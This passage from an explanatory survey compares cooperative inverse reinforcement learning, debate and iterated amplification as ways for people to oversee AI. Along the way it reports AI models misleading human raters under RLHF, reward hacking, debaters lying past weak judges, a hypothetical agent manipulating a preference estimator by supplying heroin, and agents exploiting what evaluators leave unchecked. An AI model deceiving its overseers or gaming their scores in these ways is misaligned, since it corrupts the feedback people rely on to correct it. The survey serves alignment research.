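# Combining cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, debate and iterated amplification to oversee AI: proposals, conflicts and evidence

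## What the three methods are and what each assumes

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), debate and iterated amplification are three proposed methods for keeping AI systems under human direction when people cannot fully state what they want or fully check what an AI produces. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced CIRL in 2016. Two overlapping teams at OpenAI introduced debate and iterated amplification in 2018. In CIRL, an AI learns what a person wants while the two act together. In debate, two AIs argue before a person, who picks the winner. In iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions with help from copies of an AI, and the AI then learns to give the same answers unaided.

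Researchers have proposed several ways to combine two of these methods, and one view is that CIRL, interpreted broadly, already includes the other two. A search of the literature up to December 2026 found no published system that trains with all three.

### Learning from human feedback, and where it fails

All three methods respond to a weakness in a simpler technique, learning from human feedback, in which people rate an AI's behaviour and training pushes the AI towards whatever earns high ratings. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the basic recipe. A person watches two clips of an AI's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and says which is better. A separate model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving every moment of behaviour a score. If the scores in the two clips add up to r₁ and r₂, the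 predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

A person who chooses this way, usually called "Boltzmann-rational", picks the better option more often, with probabilities set by a fixed formula, but still makes mistakes. The team also allowed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, since people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. The AI then learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to raise its predicted score, while new comparisons keep correcting the reward model. With about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a behaviour for which nobody had a scoring formula. The rater only had to recognise a good backflip, not know how to perform one.

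When raters cannot recognise good work, training can reward behaviour that merely looks correct, a concern raised in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026). Wen, Zhong and colleagues tried to measure this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), where RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then paid people to judge the results, with three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. People approved the models' output 6 to 14 percentage points more often after training, depending on the set-up, while correctness barely changed. In one question-answering set-up, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

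Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in the original study's code and think these may account for a large part of its findings. The bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually prone to reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task well. When they corrected one of the experiments, the effect did not appear. They do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but the size of the effect in ordinary training remains unclear.

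There is less doubt that people often fail to tell good work from bad. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, a 2024 study, participants could not distinguish AI answers to medical questions from doctors' answers. They rated even low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors', and were willing to act on them. Ratings from such a group would carry little information about medical accuracy, whichever training method used them.

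Scalable oversight is the general problem of supervising AI reliably on tasks that an unaided person cannot judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds the condition that supervision must remain reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning under review. It lists debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling (training each AI on feedback from people who had help from the previous AI) among the approaches. CIRL is not on the list because it grew out of a different question, how a machine can discover a goal that nobody has written down.

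These protocols are not yet standard practice. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, report progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production. They also expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers well before any single piece of it exceeds what experts can understand.

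### An invented case

Suppose a woman with a serious illness asks an AI to recommend a treatment plan. She has not told it how she weighs comfort against length of life. The plan relies on the claim that one of the proposed drugs is safe with the heart medicine she already takes, which she has no way to assess. It is also two hundred pages of doses, schedules, tests and fallbacks, more than she or her doctor could check line by line. If she just rated the plan, her rating would mostly reflect how reassuring it sounded.

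CIRL addresses her unstated priorities, debate addresses the technical claim, and iterated amplification addresses the length. The main reason to combine the methods is that solving one of these problems leaves the others unsolved. An AI that had learned her priorities perfectly could still be wrong about the drug. A debate that settled the drug question would not show whether she would give up three months of life to spend fewer days in hospital. Carefully checking all two hundred pages would be wasted effort if the plan pursued the wrong aim.

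### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal, or reward function, that would explain a person's actions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two faults in using it to align a robot with a person. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning and adopts the goal it infers will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent aim of serving the person's goal. The second fault is harder to fix. The method assumes that the person acts efficiently and alone, which leaves no room for teaching. People who know that a machine is learning from them explain things, exaggerate and show it where the spare coffee is.

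Their remedy was to model the situation as a game with two players who receive the same reward. Formally, a CIRL game consists of

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

where

- S is the set of possible states of the world;
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and to the robot;
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) gives the probability of the next state s′, given the present state and both players' actions;
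- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters θ, where θ encodes what the human cares about, never changes, and is visible only to the human;
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward, which both players receive;
- P₀ is the probability distribution from which chance draws the first state and θ, and both players know it;
- γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count against earlier ones.

The game begins with a randomly drawn state and value of θ. Only the human sees θ, so the robot has to infer it from what the human does. At each step both players observe the state, choose actions, see what the other did and receive the same reward. In the invented case, θ would be the weight that the patient puts on comfort, and her actions would include answering questions and choosing between smaller options.

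Because the reward is common to both, nobody has to write teaching or learning into the rules. The human gains by being informative, since a better-informed robot is more helpful to her, and *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) gives this as the reason for the word "cooperative". (Learning from human feedback fits the same mould, as a game in which the human can do nothing except state preferences.)

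Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the incentive with a small factory. The human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She moves first and can make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot watches, then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considered only her own move, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. But the robot would respond to two staples by making 90 more, worth 45.9, and to one of each by making 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own move and gains her 4.1 on the robot's. Across both moves, this choice is worth 51 whatever θ is, while making only staples is worth 92(1 − θ) and making only paperclips is worth 92θ. So in the best solution she makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92,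 whereas an expert acting in isolation would do so only when θ is exactly one half.

The same effect appeared in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward settings. The robot estimated the goal better from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert demonstrations. An algorithm played the human, so the result supports the mathematics but provides little evidence about how real people teach.

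#### Planning over the robot's beliefs

Games in which two players hold private information are generally extremely hard to solve, because each player may have to reason about everything the other has seen. In CIRL the only private information is θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this makes the problem much simpler, because one can replace the two players with a single imaginary coordinator who does not know θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule of the form "if your θ is this, do that".

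The resulting problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of one agent planning when it cannot observe the full state. It has |S| × |Θ| hidden states, one for each pairing of a world state with a reward parameter θ. An optimal pair of strategies therefore needs only the current state and the robot's belief, meaning the probability it assigns to each possible θ.

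The reduced problem can still be large. With three human actions and ten possible values of θ, the coordinator must choose among 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rules for the human at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor by using the fact that the human has full information. It also relaxes the assumption that the human acts perfectly rationally.

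#### What CIRL takes for granted

The optimal solution is the best the pair could do if they agreed on their strategies before the human saw θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call such agreement infeasible in practice because nobody can program the human. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a robot that helps a person who is still finding out which option is best. Strategies in which the person's choices serve purely as signals can achieve the best possible learning, but they do arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes the signals differently from how the person encodes them.

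The definition also gives both players some knowledge that the patient lacks. They observe the state of the world and know the rules for how it responds to their actions, so a dispute over whether two drugs interact badly cannot arise in the game. CIRL is the simplest kind of assistance game. Other kinds let each player see only part of the situation. Dylan Hadfield-Menell told Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, that he regards assistance games primarily as a tool for analysis. He thought that building the AI systems of the time as solutions to such games would not meaningfully reduce the risk of catastrophe on its own, because those systems' inference methods could not track uncertainty about human goals well enough.

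### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, start from the case in which a person cannot judge an answer even after seeing it. Their game has five steps:

1. Two AI agents receive a question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
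5. Training raises each agent's chance of winning, and since one agent's win is the other's loss, the game is zero-sum.

Normally both agents are copies of one model, which keeps them evenly matched. After training, a user can stop at step 2 and take the answer.

In the invented case, one agent says that the new drug is safe with the patient's heart medicine. The other objects that both drugs slow the heart. The first replies that the combined effect stays below the level at which doctors worry, and the second points to a dosing table that shows it reaching that level. The patient then only needs to compare two numbers. A full account would be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and she has seen one path through it. That path is informative because each agent had a strong incentive to steer it towards the weakest point in the other's argument.

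Debate depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie, a claim Irving and colleagues put at the centre of their proposal. They treat it as an empirical claim that could hold for some questions and judges but not others.

#### The PSPACE result

The theoretical case for debate comes from an analogy with complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. In the analogy, the human judge is a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If this judge answers questions alone, it can solve the class of problems called P. If an AI supplies a solution and the judge only checks it, as one might check a completed sudoku, the judge can settle problems in the larger class NP. If an opponent may then reply, the question becomes whether there is a statement x such that, for every reply y,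 the judge still accepts x. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every".

If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play in a debate settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. These include perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of moves, where the judge could not search all the possibilities in any practical amount of time.

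Counting prime numbers shows how such a weak judge can catch a false answer. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰, a range of about 10³⁰ numbers. The first agent states a total for the whole range and a total for the lower half. If the overall total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and the second agent says which. The first agent then splits that half in the same way, and the process repeats. After about a hundred rounds, the two agents disagree about a single number, and the judge exposes the first agent's false claim by testing whether that number is prime.

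Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy only. The theorem concerns optimal play before a judge that is a fixed program. It does not establish that training will find optimal play or that people judge as consistently as a program. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) raises a different doubt, that an AI's advantage over people may lie less in computing power, which the PSPACE argument concerns, than in facts about the world that it has learned and they have not. The drug question fits this description better than the prime-counting one does. Beth Barnes, who tested debate rules with human players, similarly told Filan that a debater may know something only in the sense that a rule of thumb worked across all its training data, and that a judge cannot check this without going back through the data.

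#### What debate asks of the judge

The 2018 paper reports one small experiment. Two agents saw a handwritten digit that was hidden from the judge, an image classifier that named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels. One agent committed to the correct digit and the other to a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. With six pixels revealed, the honest agent won 88.9% of the time. When the dishonest agent did not have to commit to a digit, the honest agent's win rate fell to 74.4%. The experiment involved no people or language, and neither agent could lie about a pixel, so it did not address the main question about human judges.

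Debate with a human judge assumes that the judge understands the final point of dispute and does not cling to a prior belief against a good argument. It also assumes that the debaters are about equally strong, since a stronger one may tell lies that the weaker cannot refute. Barnes stressed that a single transcript proves little, because a win is evidence only if the loser would have raised every relevant criticism. If debate works, it does so by shaping the model over many rounds of training. A reward model can replace the human judge in most of those rounds, assuming that judging is easier than debating.

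Debate also relies on the judge having her own standard of what is useful. If the patient has not worked out what she wants, two honest agents can agree on every fact about the treatment and still leave her with no basis for choosing. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* points out that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how people interpret it, so a debate may verify the right statement and still steer the judge's choice.

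### Iterated amplification

Some tasks are too big for one person to take in. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) give the examples of setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. They propose building the training signal for such tasks from smaller judgements that a person can make.

Call the person H and the AI model X. Amplifyᴴ(X) denotes the team made up of H and several copies of X, and training alternates between using the team and imitating it:

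1. Amplification. H receives a question Q and thinks of a sub-question that would help. A copy of X answers it. After several sub-questions, H combines the replies into an answer A.
2. Distillation. X trains on many such pairs of Q and A until it can go from question to answer directly, without the team.
3. Repetition. The improved X takes the place of the old one as H's assistant, and the team can now handle harder questions.

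At first the model, X, answers at random, so the human, H, has to answer questions alone. X learns to copy H's answers to easy questions. H can then break slightly harder questions into easy ones that X can answer, and X learns to answer the harder ones too. To save human time, another model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, and it generates most of the training data.

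Each round deepens the tree of sub-questions that X imitates. If H asks five sub-questions each time, six rounds correspond to 5⁶, or 15,625, small questions at the bottom, although nobody writes out the whole tree. In the ideal limit, X answers as a person would who could consult copies of herself, who could consult further copies, and so on without end. Researchers call this limit HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". They hope that a structure built entirely of well-meaning people doing small tasks will give trustworthy answers to large questions. Like debate, it can solve problems in the complexity class PSPACE.

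For the two-hundred-page plan, H could be a doctor. She might ask whether the dosing schedule is consistent, whether the tests would catch the known side effects in time, and whether each fallback suits the emergency it is meant for. A copy of the model would answer each question, splitting it further if necessary. She would read a few summaries instead of the plan itself.

#### What amplification takes for granted

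The key assumption is that a person can coordinate several copies of X to do better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues require only a small improvement. A team that performs 10% better than a single copy still gives X something to learn from, and the copies can work one after another if the task does not allow parallel work. They point to human organisations, which often outperform individuals despite office politics, a problem that copies of a model would not have.

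Their experiments tested the training loop but not this assumption. In five algorithmic puzzles, a hand-written program split the questions in place of a human. One puzzle was to find where an item ends up after someone shuffles 64 items many times by the same rule. The program halved the number of shuffles and asked about each half. The model learned all five puzzles almost as fast as it did from correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. But Christiano and colleagues say the results do not show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* warns that some tasks do not divide cleanly, and that a sub-question that is vague or has lost its context can produce new errors.

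The person's values enter amplification only through how she chooses sub-questions and weighs the replies, and no separate step infers them. Christiano and colleagues regard this as an advantage over inverse reinforcement learning. To learn what people would want on tasks beyond their grasp, an inverse method needs a model of how human thinking goes wrong, and behaviour alone cannot show whether that model is right because nobody observes the true preferences. The drawback is that amplification can only pass on priorities that H brings to the task. If the doctor plays H and does not know how the patient weighs comfort against time, no number of sub-questions about dosing will supply the answer.

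### The assumptions side by side

The table sets the three methods beside learning from human feedback.

| Method | What it assumes about the human | Who plays with or against whom | What signal trains the AI | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | Can recognise good behaviour on sight, with some random error | One AI acts and a person compares its behaviour | Scores from a reward model fitted to the comparisons | Behaviour that people prefer |
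| CIRL | Knows her own goal, sees the state of the world, and acts in a way the AI can interpret | Human and AI play together for one shared reward | The human's actions, which update the AI's belief about θ | The highest expected total of the human's true reward |
| Debate | Can judge the last point in dispute fairly, and already has a standard for what is useful | Two AIs play against each other before a judge | The judge's verdict, or a reward model's prediction of it | Honest answers win when both sides play as well as possible |
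| Iterated amplification | Can split questions and combine answers so that the team beats a single copy | A human works with copies of the AI | The answers that the human and the copies reach together | A model that answers as a very large team of copies of the person would |

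## The view that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning already contains the other two

CIRL describes a situation in which one party knows what it wants and the other has to find out. Debate and amplification are procedures for training a model. If the description is broad enough, the two procedures may be particular ways of playing the CIRL game. Carroll (2018) argued for this reading in *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*. He restated six methods, including ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, learning from human preferences, amplification and debate, as CIRL games with extra assumptions about the players.

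There is a good case for doing this. The definition of CIRL puts no limit on what the human's actions can be, so they can include demonstrations, verdicts on a debate, or sub-questions put to a copy of the model. The two players also have a goal that does not depend on the method. If πᴴ and πᴿ are the strategies of the human and the robot, both players want to maximise

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ],

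the expected total of the human's true reward, with later rewards counting for less. A judge's verdict or a rater's score is only a stand-in for this quantity. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described even supervised learning, in which a model trains on labelled examples, as a language for specifying goals, and an effective one for labelling images. CIRL offers a way to ask how well each such language conveys what a person wants.

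The framework has already produced one useful criticism of ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Carroll's scheme treats it as a CIRL game with two phases, in which an expert demonstrates and the robot then acts on the reward it has inferred. Acting this way is the robot's best response to an expert who behaves as if alone, but it forgoes the gains from deliberate teaching. One can examine debate in the same way. A verdict picks one of two winners, so it carries at most one bit of information. If the patient might put any of ten different weights on comfort, it would take at least four debates to be sure of identifying the right one from verdicts alone, whereas she could state it in a sentence.

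### Amplification as repeated teaching

Carroll translates amplification into a game with any number of teaching phases, either followed by a deployment phase or interleaved with deployment phases. Each teaching phase corresponds to one round of amplification and distillation. It is also a smaller CIRL game, in which the robot copies the human on the assumption that doing what she does will earn her a high reward. In deployment, the robot answers the human's questions.

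This robot never needs a belief about θ, even though inferring θ is the robot's main task in CIRL. It takes on the priorities of whoever trains it, but it need not hold a separate estimate of them that it could revise when it meets a patient who wants something else.

The translation also leaves out the reason for expecting amplification to work: the human gets better help each round. The CIRL formalism gives no reason to expect that a person with several copies will outperform one copy, even if the earlier models are fitted into the game as part of the state of the world. Carroll rests the method on two conditions that CIRL does not supply: the human must be able to split and recombine tasks in a way that reflects her considered judgement, and copying her must preserve alignment in every round.

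### Debate as rounds of argument

Carroll's version of debate keeps the usual order of question, arguments and verdict, but he treats the verdict as evidence about the human's values. The AI updates its beliefs, becomes a better debater and so helps the human and AI earn more reward.

Debate is hard to express as CIRL because CIRL has one robot, which shares the human's reward, while debate has two agents with opposed rewards. If the winner gets +1 and the loser −1, those rewards cannot both equal the human's. Debate can still fit if the "robot" is the whole system, meaning both debaters and the rule that trains them. That system could serve the human even though its parts compete, much as a court can serve the public while each lawyer tries to win. This is coherent, but it moves the competition out of the CIRL game and into the robot's internal workings. CIRL stipulates that the robot shares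 the human's reward, whereas the competition in debate is meant to get helpful answers from agents that are rewarded for winning.

Many verdicts also contain no information about values. By Bayes' rule, a verdict v changes the AI's belief about θ according to

P(θ | v) = P(v | θ) P(θ) / P(v).

How the patient weighs comfort against length of life does not affect whether the new drug and the heart medicine together slow the heart too much. A judge who rules on the evidence would therefore be equally likely to reach a given verdict for every value of θ, so the verdict would not change the belief about θ. The debate would still be useful, because the patient would learn a fact about the drug. But this kind of factual dispute cannot arise in CIRL itself, so the containment claim is more plausible for the wider class of assistance games.

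Carroll thought that CIRL made stronger assumptions about people than the methods he fitted into it. A CIRL solution relies on a model of human behaviour throughout the interaction, whatever form it takes, and expects the human to estimate the robot's beliefs and plan around them. Debate and amplification rest on the assumption that careful deliberation is the closest available thing to aligned behaviour, and they set up situations meant to encourage it. Rewriting them as CIRL games reintroduces a detailed model of the human, which they were partly designed to avoid.

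CIRL seems to contain debate and amplification as possible strategies. This is a weak kind of containment, because a game this general can represent almost any way for a person to train a machine. Being a possible strategy does not make either method a solution of the game.

### One system that both estimates and acts

Rohin Shah, who leads safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, groups the methods for a different reason. He thinks CIRL, amplification and debate all aim at a single system that both works out what people want and acts on it. He said this in an exchange with Stuart Armstrong, who had argued in *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* that giving an AI starting probabilities over human preferences achieves little. Armstrong argued that almost the entire problem lies in how the AI updates those probabilities, because it can infer preferences from observations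 only by assuming how the two are connected.

Shah considered a design with two separate parts:

1. An estimator assigns probabilities to possible reward functions and updates them on the assumption that the person is Boltzmann-rational. At the end of an episode, it uses its final probabilities to score everything that happened.
2. An actor, which has an accurate model of the world, chooses its actions to maximise that score.

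In his example, an actor of this kind would give a person heroin, expecting the person to ask for more. The estimator would take the requests as evidence that the person loves heroin, and the actor could then score highly by supplying it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the estimator starts with a 10% probability that the person truly values heroin. It assumes that someone who does would ask for another dose 90% of the time, and someone who does not would ask 20% of the time. One request raises its estimate to 33%, and three in a row raise it to 91%. The actor's model of addiction correctly predicts that nearly everyone will ask, so the actor can plan to raise the estimate. It could not do this if the estimator had the same model.

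A single Bayesian system cannot make such a plan, because it uses the same model to predict the request and to interpret it. With the figures above, it expects a request 27% of the time. A request would raise its estimate to 33%, and no request would lower it to about 1.4%. Weighted by their probabilities, these average out at the original 10%. In general, for any action and the observations o that might follow it,

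Σₒ P(o) P(θ | o) = P(θ).

The system can expect to learn something, but it cannot expect its beliefs to move in a direction it chooses. Shah argues that an optimal CIRL policy must have this property, because the game's true reward function stays fixed and the policy maximises expected reward under the initial probabilities.

An optimal CIRL policy can still do serious harm. Shah accepted that if the game's model of human behaviour is mistaken, the AI might offer heroin to find out whether the person likes it, misread the request for more, and keep supplying it. The AI would not be deliberately corrupting its own evidence. Armstrong replied that the two-part system would not be cheating by its own standards either, since its rule for interpreting behaviour counts heroin as a good way to satisfy the person.

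The guarantee also depends on θ staying fixed within an episode. If heroin changes what the person wants, the game no longer describes the situation, and we can no longer use the theory to predict what the policy will do. Milder influences raise the same problem. For example, asking the patient how she weighs comfort against time may lead her to form a preference she did not have before.

It is less clear how far the argument extends to the other two methods. Shah considered treating amplification as a two-part design, with the amplified team as estimator and the distilled model as actor. He found the analogy forced, and pointed out that the estimator is meant to be smarter than the actor in amplification. The argument seems to apply more to debate, because when a reward model stands in for the judge during training, each debater is an actor that earns its reward from a separate estimator.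 An opponent may expose attempts to manipulate that estimator, but this protection comes from competition, not from CIRL.

### The case for assistance over reward learning

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Shah and his co-authors, develops the argument for a single system. Shah explained the paper on the podcast TalkRL in April 2022. In reward learning, one module estimates what the human wants and a second module acts on that estimate. In what the paper calls assistance, one system does both jobs and can plan its learning and its other actions together. Uncertainty about what the human wants does not by itself distinguish the two approaches, because the estimate in reward learning may also be a set of probabilities.

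His main example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice while she is out and can't be reached. It does not know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. An assistive robot makes the crust, waits for Alice to come home, asks which filling she wants and finishes the pie. A pure reward learner cannot form this plan, because its acting module has no action for asking a question and cannot plan around an answer that will arrive later.

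A combined system can also tell which questions are worth asking. Shah imagined a household robot that asks its owner when she likes to eat dinner, then what colour she would paint the house, then where she would hide if aliens arrived from Mars. Each answer would reveal something about her reward function. But only a system that can predict its own future actions can see that it will probably never need the last answer, and so can wait to ask until an invasion looks likely.

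The third benefit is learning from people as they work. If the robot sees someone gathering ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl straight away. A reward learner could help only the next time, after watching the whole job. Shah said that alternating ten steps of learning with ten steps of action would not solve this problem, because the two modules still would not inform each other.

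The paper also shows formally that an assistance game with one phase for communication and a later phase for action is equivalent to reward learning. This matters for Carroll's translations, which divide amplification into teaching and deployment and place the human's verdict at the end of a debate. Restating a method as a CIRL game does not give it the advantages of assistance if it still separates learning from acting. For example, an AI that learns while acting could start on the tests that every treatment plan requires and ask the patient about comfort while waiting for the results, but a debate about a finished plan would come too late for that.

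The paper attributes all these benefits to optimal agents but does not show how to build one. Shah noted that an optimal assistant would have to keep and update probabilities for every reward function Alice might have, which is computationally intractable in general.

Researchers have made progress on narrower versions of the problem. *AssistanceZero* (2025) moved from games with around ten possible goals or fewer to an environment with roughly 10⁴⁰⁰. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. The assistant sees only the human's actions, and the paper measures how far the pair's total reward falls short of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned in hindsight. The human's preferences may change from round to round, but the preferences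 and both players' actions come from finite lists. These results weaken the objection that nobody can solve assistance games, but they don't show whether a general-purpose model trained in the usual way would behave like the assistant in a solved game.

### Shah's objection

Shah thinks assistance games describe well what people should want from an AI, but he does not work on them as a training method, mainly because of how deep learning produces capable systems. Training searches a vast space of possible programs for one that scores well, and the program it finds is the intelligent system. To provide CIRL's safety benefits, that program would itself have to remain uncertain about what people want and reduce its uncertainty by observing them.

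Training does not ensure this, because it constrains only what the program does on the training inputs. Many different programs behave identically on those inputs, and some of them may not reason about human wants as CIRL prescribes. An AI could learn the rule "ask about comfort whenever the request is medical" and pass every medical test without representing anyone's preferences. Researchers call this an inner alignment problem, meaning that a sound training objective may still produce a model that pursues something else.

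Shah said he would be more enthusiastic about assistance games if progress seemed likely to come from explicit planning or search, where designers could write the uncertainty into the program. He also doubted that good methods for handling explicit probabilities over very complicated reward functions would arrive before very capable AI. His objection still largely applies, because the leading AI systems are still built with large-scale deep learning.

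### A design or a description?

If Shah is right, CIRL could specify the behaviour that people want, and debate or amplification could help them train a model to produce it. The plan he described on TalkRL was similar. He distinguished how people train a system from what the trained system does, and suggested that human feedback could reward an AI for asking when an important preference is unclear and for guessing when little is at stake. He wanted the people giving feedback to be as competent as possible, helped by tools for inspecting the model's reasoning and by other AIs that look for inputs on which it behaves badly. Debate and amplification would be natural additions to these aids.

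For the treatment plan, the AI might draft all two hundred pages without asking the patient about comfort, and two debaters would then argue over whether it should have asked. CIRL would give the judge a standard for deciding this. If the right plan is worth 10 units more to the patient than the wrong one, and the AI would guess correctly 60% of the time, asking gains 4 units on average, so the AI should ask unless interrupting her would do more than 4 units of harm. Amplification could help the judge check whether the two plans differ as much as the debaters say.

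In this example, the three methods do different jobs, and none has to contain the others. But the example assumes two figures that are difficult to establish, that the plans differ by 10 units and that the AI's guess is right 60% of the time. A judge who does not know the patient's θ cannot get these figures from the debate. A designer would also have to decide whether to reward the debaters for winning, for improving the assistant's behaviour, or for some mixture of the two. Neither Carroll's translation nor Shah's plan settles this.

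Better judging would not fully answer Shah's objection either. Debate and amplification can make the score more accurate, but many programs could still get the same score for different reasons. He therefore wanted people to inspect the model's reasoning as well as its behaviour, so that they could select systems that reach the right outcome for the right reasons. Such inspection would have to come from outside all three methods.

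For now, the division of labour only describes how the methods could fit together. It would become a design if someone wrote a training objective that scored asking against acting, specified who supplies the values in that score, and tested the trained model on preferences unlike those it was trained on.

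## The view that values should be learned from evaluators helped by AI

One way to turn this division of labour into a training method is to have people judge an AI's work with help from other AIs, through amplification or debate. A reward model learns to predict the people's judgements, and an agent trains on the reward model's scores. The people supply the values, and the helpers supply facts, summaries and criticisms that the people could not have produced themselves.

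For this layered design to work, AI help has to improve people's judgements, a reward model fitted to those judgements has to capture what people value, and an agent trained on that reward model has to behave well.

The patient's case shows why help might matter for learning values as well as for catching mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that plan A would give her twelve months to live, with sixty days in hospital, and plan B nine months, with twenty days in hospital. She would give up three months to avoid forty days in hospital, so B is better for her. But a reassuring summary leads her to think that A also means twenty days, and she picks A. A reward model trained on her choice and the true figures would learn that she cares more about the three months than about the forty days, which is backwards. If a helper had pointed out the real number of days, she would have picked B, and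 the reward model would have learned the right trade-off.

### Recursive reward modelling

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed building up this kind of help in rounds:

1. People train an agent, A₁, with ordinary reward modelling on a task that they can evaluate unaided.
2. A₁ helps people evaluate the work of a second agent, A₂, on a harder task. A reward model learns from these evaluations, and A₂ trains on its scores.
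3. The process repeats, with each agent Aₖ₋₁ helping people to evaluate the next agent, Aₖ.

The helper might look up background information, summarise large amounts of data, interpret the new agent's internal workings or solve a smaller problem the person gives it. The scheme assumes that a reward model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce one. Leike and colleagues accept that the second assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, but expect it to hold if the person also asks for an explanation, since explanations are usually easier to check than to write.

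Their main example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Training it on plain feedback would take evaluators a very long time, because they would have to read every draft in full. Helpers could instead summarise the plot, check the spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do these jobs, so people can judge whether a helper has done them well. The evaluator then uses the helpers' reports to judge the novel.

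Leike and colleagues regard this as a form of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling instead of the imitation used by Christiano and colleagues. An agent that imitates the amplified team can only learn to answer as the team would, whereas an agent trained on evaluations may find any behaviour that the evaluators rate highly, including solutions that no person would have thought of and reward hacking. Leike and colleagues expected imitation of expert reasoning to produce more interpretable and trustworthy agents, but thought it might not be economically competitive.

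#### The analogy with logical claims

The paper borrows its theoretical argument from the complexity analogy for debate, with a helper's assistance in place of an opponent's reply. Plain reward modelling resembles the claim

∃x φ(x),

where ∃ means "there is", x is the agent's behaviour and φ is the person's verdict that it is acceptable. With one helper, the claim becomes

∃x ∀y φ(x, y),

where ∀ means "for every", A₂ proposes x and A₁ responds with some assistance y. For the novel, the claim might be that there is a draft that the reader would still accept whatever a helper pointed out about it. The person scores y for how well it helps in judging x, which trains A₁, and scores x with the help of y, which trains A₂.

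Mathematicians can write almost every statement they care about with a finite number of alternations between ∃ and ∀. Since each further level of recursion adds one alternation, Leike and colleagues take this as a sign that the method could cover a very wide range of tasks. As with debate, the analogy assumes very capable players. "For every y" holds only if the helper can find the y that would change the person's mind, and a weak helper might point out a spelling mistake but miss a hole in the plot.

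#### Omissions and accumulated errors

The person also has to divide up the evaluation so that it covers every aspect of the work. If nobody assesses one aspect, the new agent may change it in whatever way raises its score on the others. For example, if the helpers check only a treatment plan's doses, tests and costs, the agent might save money by sending the patient to a hospital four hours from home. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose how to split the evaluation while another names what the split leaves out. This adds some of debate's criticism to amplification, but the person still has to judge whether the missing item matters.

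They leave open whether errors accumulate from one round to the next. A simple model shows what is at stake. Let eₖ be the percentage of evaluations that are wrong in round k, and suppose that

eₖ = c eₖ₋₁ + ε,

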